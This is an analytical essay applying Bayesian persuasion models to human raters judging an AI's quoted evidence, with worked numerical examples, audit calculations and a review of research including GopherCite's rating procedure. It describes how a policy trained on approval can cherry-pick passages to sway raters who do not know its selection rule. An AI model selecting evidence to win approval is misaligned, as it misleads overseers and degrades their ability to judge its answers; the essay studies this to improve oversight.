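# Can human raters know how an AI chose its evidence? Bayesian updating on selected passages

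## What a Bayesian rater has to know about how evidence was chosen

AI systems that answer questions from a set of documents often quote passages to support their answers. Developers commonly train such systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called raters judge the answers and developers adjust the system to produce more of what the raters approve. The policy is the trained system, viewed as a rule that turns a question and its sources into an answer with passages. The selection rule is the part of the policy that decides which passages the rater sees, out of all those it could have shown.

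Suppose a rater sees one passage from a long report, quoted exactly, that supports the claim. The passage is a fair sample of the report if the policy picked it at random, but it is much weaker evidence if the policy searched the whole report for the one line in favour. The rater cannot tell which happened by reading the passage. This matters because training on approval rewards a policy for showing whatever wins approval, whether or not it is typical of the sources.

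Economists' standard model of such situations comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A sender controls what information a receiver gets to see. The receiver is Bayesian, meaning that she uses Bayes' rule to update her probabilities on evidence. Two recent papers apply the model to AI. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) make the sender a misaligned AI system and the receiver its human user. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) offers an interpretation of RLHF as a process that shapes a system's text into a persuasive signal, though the paper is about following instructions rather than about evidence.

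In the standard model, the receiver knows the rule the sender uses to choose what to show her. People who rate AI answers may well not know the AI's rule, and much of the benefit the model predicts for them depends on knowing it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model with a courtroom example. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when her belief in guilt is 0.5 or more. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert witness) and must by law report the full outcome.

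In the model, an investigation is a signal structure, which gives the probability of each thing the judge might be told under each possible truth. If the prosecutor runs an uninformative investigation, the judge always acquits. If he runs one that settles the matter, she convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. His best choice is between these two. It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent defendants.

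Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the investigation flags all 30 of them along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, since the model assumes that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The 40 unflagged defendants are certainly innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The exact tie is a simplification. Chen and Lin (2023) point out in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* that the prosecutor can flag slightly fewer innocent defendants, so that the judge clearly prefers to convict, and lose only a few convictions.

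Half the defendants this judge convicts are guilty, as she believes, so nobody has deceived her. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a literature review, describes such beliefs as well calibrated, meaning that among all the cases in which the receiver gives a claim a certain probability, the claim is true in that proportion.

### Bayes plausibility and two bounds

The prosecutor cannot get 70 or 90 convictions out of 100 because the judge's beliefs must average to her prior of 0.3. She ends with a belief of 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in 40 percent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This is true in general. The probability of an outcome, multiplied by the belief in guilt after that outcome, is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the outcome occurs. Adding these up over all outcomes gives the probability that the defendant is guilty, which is the prior.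 This property is called Bayes plausibility, and it means that correctly computed posteriors, averaged over everything the receiver might see, equal the prior. A sender can therefore push beliefs up in some cases only by letting them fall in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any spread of beliefs with the right average, some signal structure produces it, so the sender can choose any such spread.

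An upper limit on approval follows in two steps. Let a claim be true with probability p, and let the rater approve when her belief is at least t. If her beliefs are correct, then at least a share t of the answers she approves are true. So t times the approval rate is at most the probability that an answer is both approved and true, which in turn is at most p. Hence

approval rate ≤ p / t.

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, that gives 0.6, the prosecutor's 60 percent. This is the approval ceiling, the most approval any selection rule can get from a Bayesian rater who knows the rule. If p is at least t, the limit no longer applies, and a policy can get full approval by showing her nothing. Yachbes and Tardos use the same inequality to prove this limit for their AI sender, which can get its preferred answer with probability at most 2p when the threshold is one half.

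The ceiling generalizes to receivers with more options and senders with more complicated aims. It can be found from the graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, this graph is a step function, equal to 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The graph's concave closure is the smallest concave function that is never below it. Here the closure rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve, which is 0.6 for a prior of 0.3. This works because a signal structure that leads to two beliefs gives the sender the payoff at the prior on the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph, and the closure traces the highest payoffs achievable this way.

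The receiver is also guaranteed a minimum payoff, the no-information floor, because she can always ignore the evidence and decide on the prior alone. A Bayesian who knows the signal structure never falls below this floor on average, because she departs from her default decision only when, given her correct beliefs, the alternative has at least as high an expected payoff.

The floor is a modest protection. A judge who acquits everybody is right 70 percent of the time. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, out of 100 defendants she convicts 30 guilty ones and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right 70 percent of the time and is no more accurate than she was without the evidence. Yachbes and Tardos show that the same is true whenever the receiver judges a single yes-or-no fact, or several independent ones, and the sender wants "yes" every time. When the facts are correlated, the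 sender's best scheme can leave the receiver better off than her prior alone would, but never by more than half. The largest gain in their examples, with six correlated facts, is about 26 percent.

### One passage, two selection rules

The courtroom numbers also apply to a rater. A claim is true with probability 0.3. Each passage in the source supports it with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the other passages. The policy shows the rater one passage. She gains 1 by approving a true claim, loses 1 by approving a false one and gets 0 by rejecting, so she approves if her belief that the claim is true is at least 0.5. Her no-information floor is 0, because without seeing a passage she would expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from approving and 0 from rejecting. The approval ceiling is 0.6, as in the courtroom example.

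The rater now sees a supportive passage and knows which of two rules the policy used to choose it. Under the first rule, the policy draws a passage at random. Under the second, best-of-5 selection, it shows the most favourable of five passages. Best-of-5 selection fails to show a supportive passage only if all five are unsupportive, which happens with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if the claim is true and 0.7⁵ = 0.16807 if it is false.

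| Step | Passage drawn at random | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of showing a supportive passage if the claim is true | 0.8 | 1 − 0.00032 = 0.99968 |
| Chance of showing one if the claim is false | 0.3 | 1 − 0.16807 = 0.83193 |
| Claim true and supportive passage shown | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.99968 = 0.2999 |
| Claim false and supportive passage shown | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.83193 = 0.5824 |
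| Supportive passage shown, in all | 0.45 | 0.8823 |
| Belief after a supportive passage | 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.533 | 0.2999 / 0.8823 = 0.340 |
| Decision | approve | reject |
| Belief after an unsupportive passage | 0.06 / 0.55 = 0.109 | 0.0001 / 0.1177 = 0.0008 |

The words on the rater's screen are the same in both columns. Under random drawing she approves, and earns 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03 on average. Under best-of-5 she rejects whatever she sees, so she earns her floor of 0 and the policy gets no approvals. She also rejects under best-of-2, because a supportive passage then appears with probability 0.96 if the claim is true and 0.51 if it is false, and seeing one brings her belief to only 0.45. A policy therefore gains nothing by searching harder for favourable passages when the rater knows how they were chosen.

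Selected evidence can be more informative than random evidence to someone who knows how it was selected. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random observation with the highest of k observations, for an evaluator who knows about the selection. Selection helps her when the noise in the observations is normally distributed and hurts her when it is exponential. Selection can also help or hurt with the passages. If the AI shows the best of five, a supportive passage has almost no force, but an unsupportive one is close to a refutation, leaving the rater with a belief of 0.0008 instead of the 0.109 she would have after a random passage. This doesn't help a rater who would have rejected anyway, but it can help one who starts at 0.7 and would approve by default. Her average payoff is 0.47 with one random passage and 0.52 with the better of two.

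### What exactly has to be known

Bayes' rule has a shorter form in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance that the policy shows this passage if the claim is true) / (chance that it shows this passage if the claim is false).

The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 3 to 7. The rater needs at least even odds to approve, so the ratio of the two chances must be at least 7/3 ≈ 2.33. The ratio is high enough for a supportive passage drawn at random (0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67) but not for the best of five (0.99968/0.83193 ≈ 1.20). Di Tillio and colleagues state the same rule for an evaluator with any prior and payoffs, who accepts when the ratio exceeds a cutoff fixed by the prior odds and the loss from each kind of error.

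So the rater needs only the ratio between the probability that the policy would show her this passage if the claim were true and the probability that it would if the claim were false. She does not need to know the network's weights, the search procedure or why training produced this policy. Two policies that work in entirely different ways call for the same belief if they show her this passage with the same two probabilities. Knowing the ratio requires much less than understanding the system, but it is still difficult, because the ratio depends on what the policy would have shown had the truth been otherwise, and she cannot learn that by studying the passage.

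The rule uses the chance of *showing* the passage, not the chance that such a passage *exists*. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern illustrate the difference with an old puzzle. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names c. Although "c will die" is true however the jailer chose his answer, a's chance of survival depends on what he does when a is the survivor and he can name either b or c. If he tosses a coin, a's chance is still 1/3. If he names c whenever he can, it rises to 1/2, which is also the answer suggested by reasoning only that the survivor must be a or b. If he avoids naming c whenever he can, a's chance is zero, because he would have named c only if b were the survivor.

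Grünwald and Halpern also discuss when one may ignore the jailer and update on the fact alone. The condition, which statisticians call coarsening at random, is that the chance of being told a fact must be the same in every state of the world in which the fact is true. A random draw of passages meets this condition, but best-of-5 does not. Suppose one of the five passages is supportive, and the policy picks at random among all the supportive passages it has found. If the claim is true, most of the other four probably support it too, and the policy picks this one with probability 0.25. If the claim is false, fewer of the others are likely to support it, and the probability is 0.55. The policy is therefore more than twice as likely to pick a given supportive passage when the claim is false, which lowers the ratio from 2.67 to 1.20.

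Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather rarely. Sometimes no rule can meet it. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), a die is rolled and one learns either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". A roll of 1 always leads to the report "1 to 4", so the condition requires that a roll of 3 always lead to it as well. But a roll of 5 always leads to "3 to 6", so a roll of 3 must also always lead to "3 to 6", which contradicts the first requirement.

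What if the rater does not know which rule the policy follows? Then she averages. For each rule she thinks possible, she takes the chance that it would show this passage if the claim is true, weights it by the probability of that rule, and adds up. She does the same for the case that the claim is false, and puts the two averages into Bayes' rule. Say she gives even odds to random drawing and best-of-5, whatever the truth about the claim:

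- if the claim is true, (0.8 + 0.99968) / 2 = 0.900;
- if the claim is false, (0.3 + 0.83193) / 2 = 0.566;
- her belief is 0.3 × 0.900 / (0.3 × 0.900 + 0.7 × 0.566) = 0.405, and she rejects.

Averaging the two beliefs from the table, 0.533 and 0.340, gives 0.437, which is too high. Supportive passages turn up about twice as often under best-of-5, so seeing one is evidence that the policy has been selecting. Averaging the chances of seeing such a passage, instead of the beliefs, accounts for this. The method relies on Kamenica and Gentzkow's observation, made in a footnote, that a sender who randomizes over several signal structures achieves nothing that some single structure would not. A rater who is unsure of the rule but has the right odds is therefore in the same position as one who knows a single blended rule. If she suspects that the policy searches harder when the claim is false, she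 uses different weights to average the chances for a false claim.

### The parts of commitment

According to Chen and Lin, the model assumes that a receiver has an accurate prior, knows the sender's signal structure, follows Bayes' rule and knows her own payoffs. A person can fail any one of these while meeting the others. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026), for instance, studies receivers who know the signal structure but move only part of the way from their prior to the correct belief. A rater who moves four-fifths of the way would go from 0.3 to 0.487 after reading a randomly drawn supportive passage, and would reject where a Bayesian would approve. Telling her more about the selection rule would not help, because her mistake is in the arithmetic.

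The model assumes that the receiver knows the signal structure. In the second of Kamenica's six steps, the receiver observes which signal structure the sender chose, before nature determines the truth. Economists have relaxed the other requirements more readily than this one. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes methods that handle receivers who lack information about the prior or choose suboptimal actions, and notes that those methods still assume receivers know the signaling scheme.

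This stipulation is usually called commitment. The sender fixes a signal structure in advance, where the receiver can see it, and cannot depart from it. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, separate commitment into three assumptions, which differ greatly in how well they hold when the sender is a policy that quotes passages.

- Information gathering is public. The receiver knows exactly which investigation the sender ran. For a rater, this means knowing which sources the policy searched and how many passages it considered.
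- Disclosure is full. The sender passes on everything the investigation turned up. A policy that reads five passages and shows one does not.
- Signals are verifiable. The sender cannot invent or misreport a result. A rater who can look up a quotation in its source has this, or something close to it.

Verifiability is the most plausible of these for passages. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study algorithms that point a human to a few facts of a case. They recommend this format for its verifiability, since the facts stay correct even if a language model picks them. They add that a misaligned designer could still deceive through the choice of facts.

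Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a prosecutor who may withhold results but cannot forge them, facing a judge who knows which investigation he ran. The outcomes are the same as when the prosecutor must disclose everything, because the judge can treat silence about a test's result as a sign that it hurt the prosecutor's case. A rater who doesn't know whether the policy read one passage or fifty can't tell whether anything was withheld. Arieli and Stewart model this case, in which the receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run, and find that under fairly general conditions the sender still does as well as with full commitment.

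Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as in any other communication game, so the ceiling of 0.6 also holds for a policy that has committed to nothing. The proof assumes that the receiver interprets the sender's behaviour correctly. A trained policy applies the same rule to every rater until someone retrains it, and in that sense it is like a committed sender, but this does not mean that the rater can see the rule.

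### Three kinds of rater

Raters can therefore be informed, uncertain or naive about a selection rule. An informed rater knows the rule and conditions on it. When a best-of-5 policy shows her a supportive passage, she believes the claim with probability 0.340. An uncertain rater does not know which rule is in use, but she holds correct odds over the candidates and applies the averaging principle. With even odds on random drawing and best-of-5, her probability is 0.405. A naive rater updates as if the policy had drawn the passage at random, so she reaches 0.533 and approves. Neither the ceiling nor the floor has to hold for her.

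Guo and Spiess formally define the naive type and the informed type, which they call "sophisticated". Their sophisticated agent conditions on the facts she sees and on the event that the algorithm selected them. Their naive agent conditions only on the facts and treats the selection as exogenous. They remark that the naive agent doesn't need to know the algorithm, so naive updating is the easiest option for anyone who doesn't know it. The uncertain type has a precedent in an earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), where the evaluator may anticipate the selection, be uncertain about it or fail to anticipate it.

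Guo and Spiess expect real decision-makers to mix these types. A hiring manager, for example, might notice that a summary leaves out the applicant's last job but take the rest at face value.

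## The view that raters can know enough about the selection

Those who think a rater can know the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule requires, or a good enough substitute, start from three facts about trained policies. A policy's weights stay the same from one question to the next, so it selects passages by a stable rule that can be known. Developers choose what to reward, so a rater who knows the reward can work out which way the policy's selection is biased. Developers can also run the policy on claims they already know to be true or false and count how often it produces a supportive passage.

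### Frozen weights as commitment

When training ends, the developer stops changing the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The same question and sources then lead to the same passage or, if the policy is partly random, to the same probability of each passage. The policy therefore has a signal structure in the persuasion model's sense. Unlike a human prosecutor, who might promise one forensic test and switch to another after meeting the defendant, a policy with frozen weights can't depart from its rule, because the rule already includes its response to every possible question.

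Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, split commitment into three acts: the sender chooses a signal structure before the game starts, honestly tells the receiver what it is, and then draws its signals from it. Frozen weights fix the AI's selection policy in advance and keep it from changing, but they don't show the rater what that policy is. Lin and colleagues list institutions with a fixed policy, such as a school's grading rules, among the usual sources of commitment. Unlike frozen weights, grading rules also show the receivers, in this case employers, what a signal means.

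Quoting word for word adds verifiability, one of the three parts of commitment that Arieli and Stewart distinguish, but it does not make the policy's search public or its disclosure complete. The weights are also only part of the selection rule. A developer who changes the policy's instructions or the index it searches changes which passages appear, even if the network stays the same.

Freezing also comes after training, and training does not produce the rule that a committed sender would choose. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that learns from rewards which message to send, through tabular Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning method. The sender occasionally tries a random message to find out what it would earn. The receiver can't tell a trial from a normal message, so she responds as she would to the usual rule. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's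 model, the judge sees every change in the prosecutor's investigation and adjusts to it, and the prosecutor has to take that into account. The learning sender never gets that feedback, and Calvano and colleagues conclude that it can only end up playing what economists call cheap talk, in which the sender picks its message freely after seeing the truth. The approval ceiling and the no-information floor still hold for an informed rater, but she can't work out the frozen rule by solving the prosecutor's problem.

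### Inferring the rule from the reward

A rater who knows that the policy is rewarded for approval can expect it to show her the most favourable evidence it has. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this expectation can be enough to make a sender reveal everything it knows, a result called unravelling.

Suppose the policy reads five passages, the rater knows that it read five, and the policy may show her any number of them.

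1. If all five support the claim, the policy shows all five. No policy with weaker evidence can copy this, so her belief rises to 0.983.
2. If four support it, the policy cannot show five supportive passages. A rater who sees four concludes that the fifth was unsupportive, since the policy would otherwise have shown it. Showing only three would make her think worse of the claim, so the policy shows all four.
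3. The same reasoning applies to three, two and one. A policy that shows nothing has nothing supportive to show.

The rater ends up knowing how many of the five passages support the claim, although nothing obliges the policy to tell her.

| Supportive passages shown, out of five read | Belief if she counts the others as unsupportive | Belief if she ignores the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008 | 0.300 |
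| 1 | 0.008 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.753 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.890 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.956 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The rater approves the claim when she sees four or five supportive passages. This earns her 0.20 on average, compared with 0.03 when she sees one passage drawn at random and 0 when she sees no evidence. She rejects the claim when she sees only three supportive passages, persuasive as they look, because two are missing.

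The argument depends on several conditions. The rater has to know how many passages the policy holds and what it is steering her to do. The policy must be unable to invent passages and must have room to show all the favorable ones. And she has to assume that any passage it leaves out is unfavorable. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts described this last condition as a strategy. A decision-maker who knows what an interested party has information about, and which outcome that party prefers, can assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. The experiments discussed later test whether people do this.

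Knowing how much the policy read is the hardest condition to meet from the answer alone. *The Compliance Gap* reports a small test of a similar problem. Its author told AI assistants to open each file individually, then asked nine people to judge from the text of the replies whether they had done so. The nine correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had followed the instruction. The log of tool calls does show whether the assistant complied, and the surrounding software writes that log, not the model. A developer could give raters such a log of the policy's searches, which would show how many passages it opened but not how it chose among them.

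Without that knowledge, unravelling can fail. In the standard example, from a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, the sender may have no evidence. Suppose a search settles whether the claim is true half the time and otherwise finds nothing. The policy stays silent if it finds that the claim is false or finds nothing. It is therefore silent on all the false claims and half of the true ones, so silence leaves the rater with a belief of 0.15/0.85 = 0.18 that the claim is true. With unravelling, her belief would have fallen to zero.

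A display that shows the rater only one passage also stops it, because a policy with one supportive passage out of five then looks the same as a policy with five. She can conclude only that at least one of the five was supportive, so her belief is the 0.340 calculated earlier for best-of-5.

#### When the rater cannot see what the policy looked for

In *Covert learning and disclosure* (*Journal of Economic Theory*), Escudé (2026) models a sender who decides in private what to find out. The receiver in the model justifiably responds by being as sceptical as the evidence allows.

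In Escudé's example, a claim is true with probability 1/4. The sender gains 1 if the receiver's belief in the claim reaches 0.4 and 3 if it reaches 0.8. The sender can say nothing or, if its own findings put the claim's probability at 0.5 or higher, present a certificate proving that they do. If the receiver could watch the investigation, the sender's best plan would leave the receiver with a belief of either 0 or 0.8. The belief would be 0.8 in 0.25/0.8 = 31 percent of cases, giving the sender an average payoff of 0.94.

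That plan fails when the receiver can't watch the investigation. Suppose she took the certificate to mean 0.8. The sender could then secretly run a laxer investigation that ends at a belief of 0 or 0.6, obtain the certificate in 42 percent of cases instead of 31, and still collect 3 each time. The sender has the same incentive at every level above 0.5, the lowest belief at which it may present the certificate. In equilibrium, therefore, the receiver takes the certificate to mean 0.5, and the sender runs the investigation that ends at 0 or 0.5. Secrecy thus lowers the sender's average payoff to 0.5.

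Escudé proves that this holds generally for senders who always prefer higher beliefs. In any equilibrium where the sender's messages change its payoff, the receiver responds to each message by adopting the lowest belief the sender could hold and still send it, which is the sender's actual belief. The receiver needs to know what each message proves but does not need to see the investigation. This result is the best theoretical support for the idea that raters don't need to be told the selection rule.

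Such equilibria are certain to arise only if the sender can prove news better than the prior, meaning that it has some message that would earn it more than the receiver's prior even on the most sceptical reading. A single quotation does not meet this condition, because a policy that found only one supportive passage among five could still show it, and the full result of that search puts the claim at 0.008, far below the prior of 0.3. Four supportive quotations from a search of five would meet it, since they put the claim at 0.861. Where no message meets the condition, Escudé finds that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender learns nothing and communicates nothing, and that no other equilibrium is better for the sender. Escudé's sender can also investigate in any way it likes, while a policy can only find what its sources contain.

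Arieli and Stewart similarly find that if the sender may be able to run several experiments, a good result from any one of them must be stronger evidence than a committed sender would need. A prosecutor can respond by ordering a stricter test, but a policy cannot make a passage stronger evidence than it is. In the running example, even the better of two passages has a ratio of only 1.88, short of the 2.33 that the rater needs.

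She can still use scepticism as a rule of thumb, treating any single supportive passage as the best of several and rejecting the claim. This guarantees her at least 0 whatever the policy does, but she gives up the 0.03 per claim she would have earned if the policy was drawing at random. With these numbers she doesn't need to know how many passages the policy read, because the ratio is already too low at two and falls as the number rises. With a prior of 0.4 she would need a ratio of only 1.5, and her decision would depend on whether the policy had read three passages (1.51) or four (1.31). A later section covers how she should handle an unknown number.

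### Measuring the two chances

A developer does not have to reason about what the policy probably does, because it can test the policy. Suppose it collects claims that experts have already shown to be false, runs the frozen policy on each and counts how often a supportive passage appears. Under best-of-5 selection the chance is 0.832, though the auditor does not know this in advance. To estimate a chance p to within a margin m with 95 percent confidence takes about

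n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

claims. With p = 0.832 and m = 0.05, that is 215. The chance for true claims is so close to 1 that fewer are needed: if all of 59 true claims produce a supportive passage, the auditor can rule out a chance below 0.95 with the same confidence. Dividing one range by the other puts the ratio between about 1.08 and 1.28, and the correct value is 1.20.

The policy may select differently for medical questions than for historical ones. To get the same precision for each of 50 types of question, the developer would need 50 × 215 = 10,750 false claims. This would be a large but otherwise ordinary labelling job.

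A much smaller audit is often enough, because the rater only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 7/3. The chance of a supportive passage for a true claim cannot exceed 1, so if the chance for a false claim is above 3/7, or 0.43, the ratio is below 7/3 and she should reject, whatever the policy does with true claims. In an audit of 20 false claims, 13 or more would produce supportive passages less than 4 percent of the time if the chance were 3/7 or less. A best-of-5 policy reaches 13 in about 99 audits out of 100, so 20 claims are enough for a rater to learn that she should not approve this policy's supportive passages.

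Best-of-5 is easy to detect because it is far from the cutoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is much harder to detect, since his best investigation flags exactly 3/7 of the innocent defendants, which is the cutoff. Estimating a chance near 3/7 to within 0.02 takes 2,352 false claims, and if the chance is exactly 3/7, no finite sample can settle whether it is above or below the cutoff. So the rule that gets the most approval from informed raters is also among those that need the most data to audit.

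#### Learning the rule from experience

*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* studies this difficulty for a receiver who has no audit and learns from experience. She sees a signal, acts, and then finds out the truth. She counts how often each truth has followed each signal and uses the frequencies as her beliefs. A rater who did this under best-of-5 would find that about 34 percent of claims with a supportive passage were true. That figure is the posterior, so she would not need to estimate the two chances separately.

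The paper measures the cost of learning by what the *sender* loses compared with facing an informed receiver. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* proves that this loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The bound is larger when there are many equally common signals and when correct beliefs lie close to a point where the receiver would change her action. The paper also gives a lower bound, for a family of games built to be hard. In a game with n possible states of the world, a sender who uses a nearly optimal scheme needs at least on the order of

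n / (ε² (ε + 1/n))

rounds to come within ε of its payoff from an informed receiver. For ε = 1/n this is n⁴, so doubling the number of states multiplies the rounds by sixteen. In a comparable game where the sender has no private information and the other player only has to learn how often it takes each action, on the order of n³ log n rounds are enough. A yes-or-no claim has only two states, so these growth rates don't forbid a rater from learning. They become relevant when a rater has to learn what evidence means across many possible answers.

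The paper also gives two methods for finding signal structures that are easy to learn. One adjusts the structure step by step to do well against a receiver with a given number of rounds of experience. The other designs it for a receiver who usually, but not always, picks her best action, which pushes her beliefs away from the cutoffs. The paper tests the first method on safety alerts for a simulated city with 40 locations, 20 possible incidents and a receiver with 100 rounds of experience. The resulting scheme gets its value from two kinds of alert, while the textbook optimum uses four, and it makes the receiver's best action clearer. A developer could similarly present quoted evidence in a few kinds of display, each of which clearly calls for approval or rejection.

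In the paper's hard games, the sender wants the receiver to understand a signal, because a receiver who misunderstands it takes actions that earn the sender nothing. By contrast, a best-of-5 policy gets all of its approvals from raters who misjudge its rule, so training on approval does not push the policy to become easier for raters to learn. The developer would have to impose that separately.

#### Auditing before deployment

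The closest formal model of an audit is in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026). The sender follows an installed rule with some probability and otherwise chooses its own message, and the receiver never learns which has happened. Before she acts, a trusted certifier gives her a sample of messages, each paired with the truth. Zhang and Li show that her decision depends only on the combined frequencies of truths and messages, so she doesn't need to separate the installed rule from the sender's own choices.

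They add a gate after the audit. The receiver gets the sender's messages only if acting on each message that could appear would be her best choice. Otherwise, she gets none and decides on her prior. In the running example, if a supportive passage is read as a recommendation to approve, a large enough audit would let random drawing through and block best-of-5. Under best-of-5, the rater would then earn her floor of 0.

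How large the audit must be depends heavily on what the auditor knows beforehand. Suppose the policy draws at random, and the auditor knows that the only alternative is best-of-5 and gives the two rules even odds. The rules produce fairly different frequencies, and after n audited claims the probability that the auditor still gives to the wrong rule is on average at most 0.86ⁿ. By Zhang and Li's formula, 53 claims then give a 95 percent chance of passing the gate. If the auditor has no list of candidate rules, the number of claims required by their general formula grows with 1/(qγ²), where q is the probability of the rarest message and γ is the smallest amount the receiver gains by following a message. Here q is 0.45 and γ is only 1/15, since a random supportive passage barely justifies approval, and the formula gives about 40,600 claims. That figure is a cautious guarantee, and the ordinary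 sampling formula suggests that about 1,900 claims would be enough to show that such a passage makes the claim more likely true than false.

Zhang and Li state that their certifier must guarantee that the sender cannot influence the sample and behaves in deployment as it did in the audit. One of the main disputes in the next section is whether anyone can guarantee this for a trained policy.

### Models of AI oversight that assume an informed human

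Several recent models of AI advice and oversight take the human's knowledge for granted. Yachbes and Tardos write in their introduction that the human receiver knows the prior and the signaling scheme, but they don't discuss how she learned them. Their limits on what a misaligned AI can do to her payoff depend on this assumption.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) describes a company that sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text processed. The company has an internal estimate of whether the language model will manage a customer's request, but it profits if the customer goes ahead, whether or not the request succeeds. In the paper's model, the company announces its signaling scheme at the start, and the customer uses that scheme to update his beliefs. The company doesn't know the customer's prior, and the paper's algorithms are for learning it, so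 the better-informed side does all the learning.

Models of oversight often go further. *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes the human an active strategic player who decides when to supervise an AI, in contrast to debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes *The Oversight Game* as a game under full information, then studies what changes when the AI knows something the human does not.

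Tong's main example shows how much can depend on knowing the AI's rule. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The grasp is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to give way, which only the robot's sensors can detect. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is about to give way, so the grasp's average value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the robot asks for oversight and she infers nothing from the request, she lets it go ahead. If she knows that it asks only when it has detected a hazard, she stops it. The second arrangement is worth an average of 96 more per decision than never asking, after subtracting 100 for each request.

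The operator can gain this only if she and the robot share an understanding of what a request means. Tong assumes a common prior and a fixed underlying policy, but partly explains how this understanding could arise. Over repeated rounds, the operator sees how the robot's proposals turn out and can also learn from its past requests.

Calvano and colleagues give the most explicit defence of an informed receiver. In their model, the receiver knows the learning sender's current rule in every period. They call this an extreme version of a person who knows that an algorithm is advising her and learns its strategy between updates. They argue that people can often tell from results that an algorithm is experimenting, and they report that their findings hold when the receiver has to learn, as long as she learns faster than the sender. When the two sides want the same thing, learning in the baseline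 case achieves at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication. When the sender wants higher actions than the receiver does, its rule never settles. In simulations, the sender keeps exaggerating, the receiver keeps correcting for it, and both do better than in any equilibrium of the standard cheap-talk game. A receiver who fell behind the updates would be correcting for an exaggeration that the sender had already changed.

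## The view that raters of a trained policy cannot know the selection

A policy with frozen weights follows a definite selection rule, but that helps a rater only if she can find out what the rule is. On this view she can't, because what she sees during training fits many different rules. She could tell them apart only with verified outcomes, which nobody has for the claims on which human oversight matters most.

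### What raters see and what developers tell them

The developers of two early systems published their rating procedures in detail. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Raters saw a question and two answers, each with a quotation and the title of the page it came from. They marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better answer.

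Menick and colleagues told the raters that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model that might lie to them, but that every quotation was genuine. Raters were to use only the information in the app, which left out the page's web address so that they would judge the quotation in isolation, more or less as a naive rater does. The instructions contain nothing about how the model chose the quotation. The warning and the guarantee therefore gave raters neither of the two probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

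Out of the raters' sight, GopherCite fetched up to ten pages from Google, drafted as many as 64 answers with quotations, and showed the one scored highest by a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers raters prefer. Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the chosen quotation but not the rest of the page, to match what the raters saw, so neither the model nor the raters could mark a quotation down for what it left out.

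When each answer was chosen from 64 drafts, raters judged 80 percent of answers to a set of short factual questions both plausible and supported, up from 50 percent. Some of that gain was probably real, since the procedure can pick a better answer as well as a more convincing quotation. Raters gave the same judgment to 83.5 percent of correct answers with evidence chosen by people. Menick and colleagues still list cherry-picking among the limitations of their method, noting that a quoted study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

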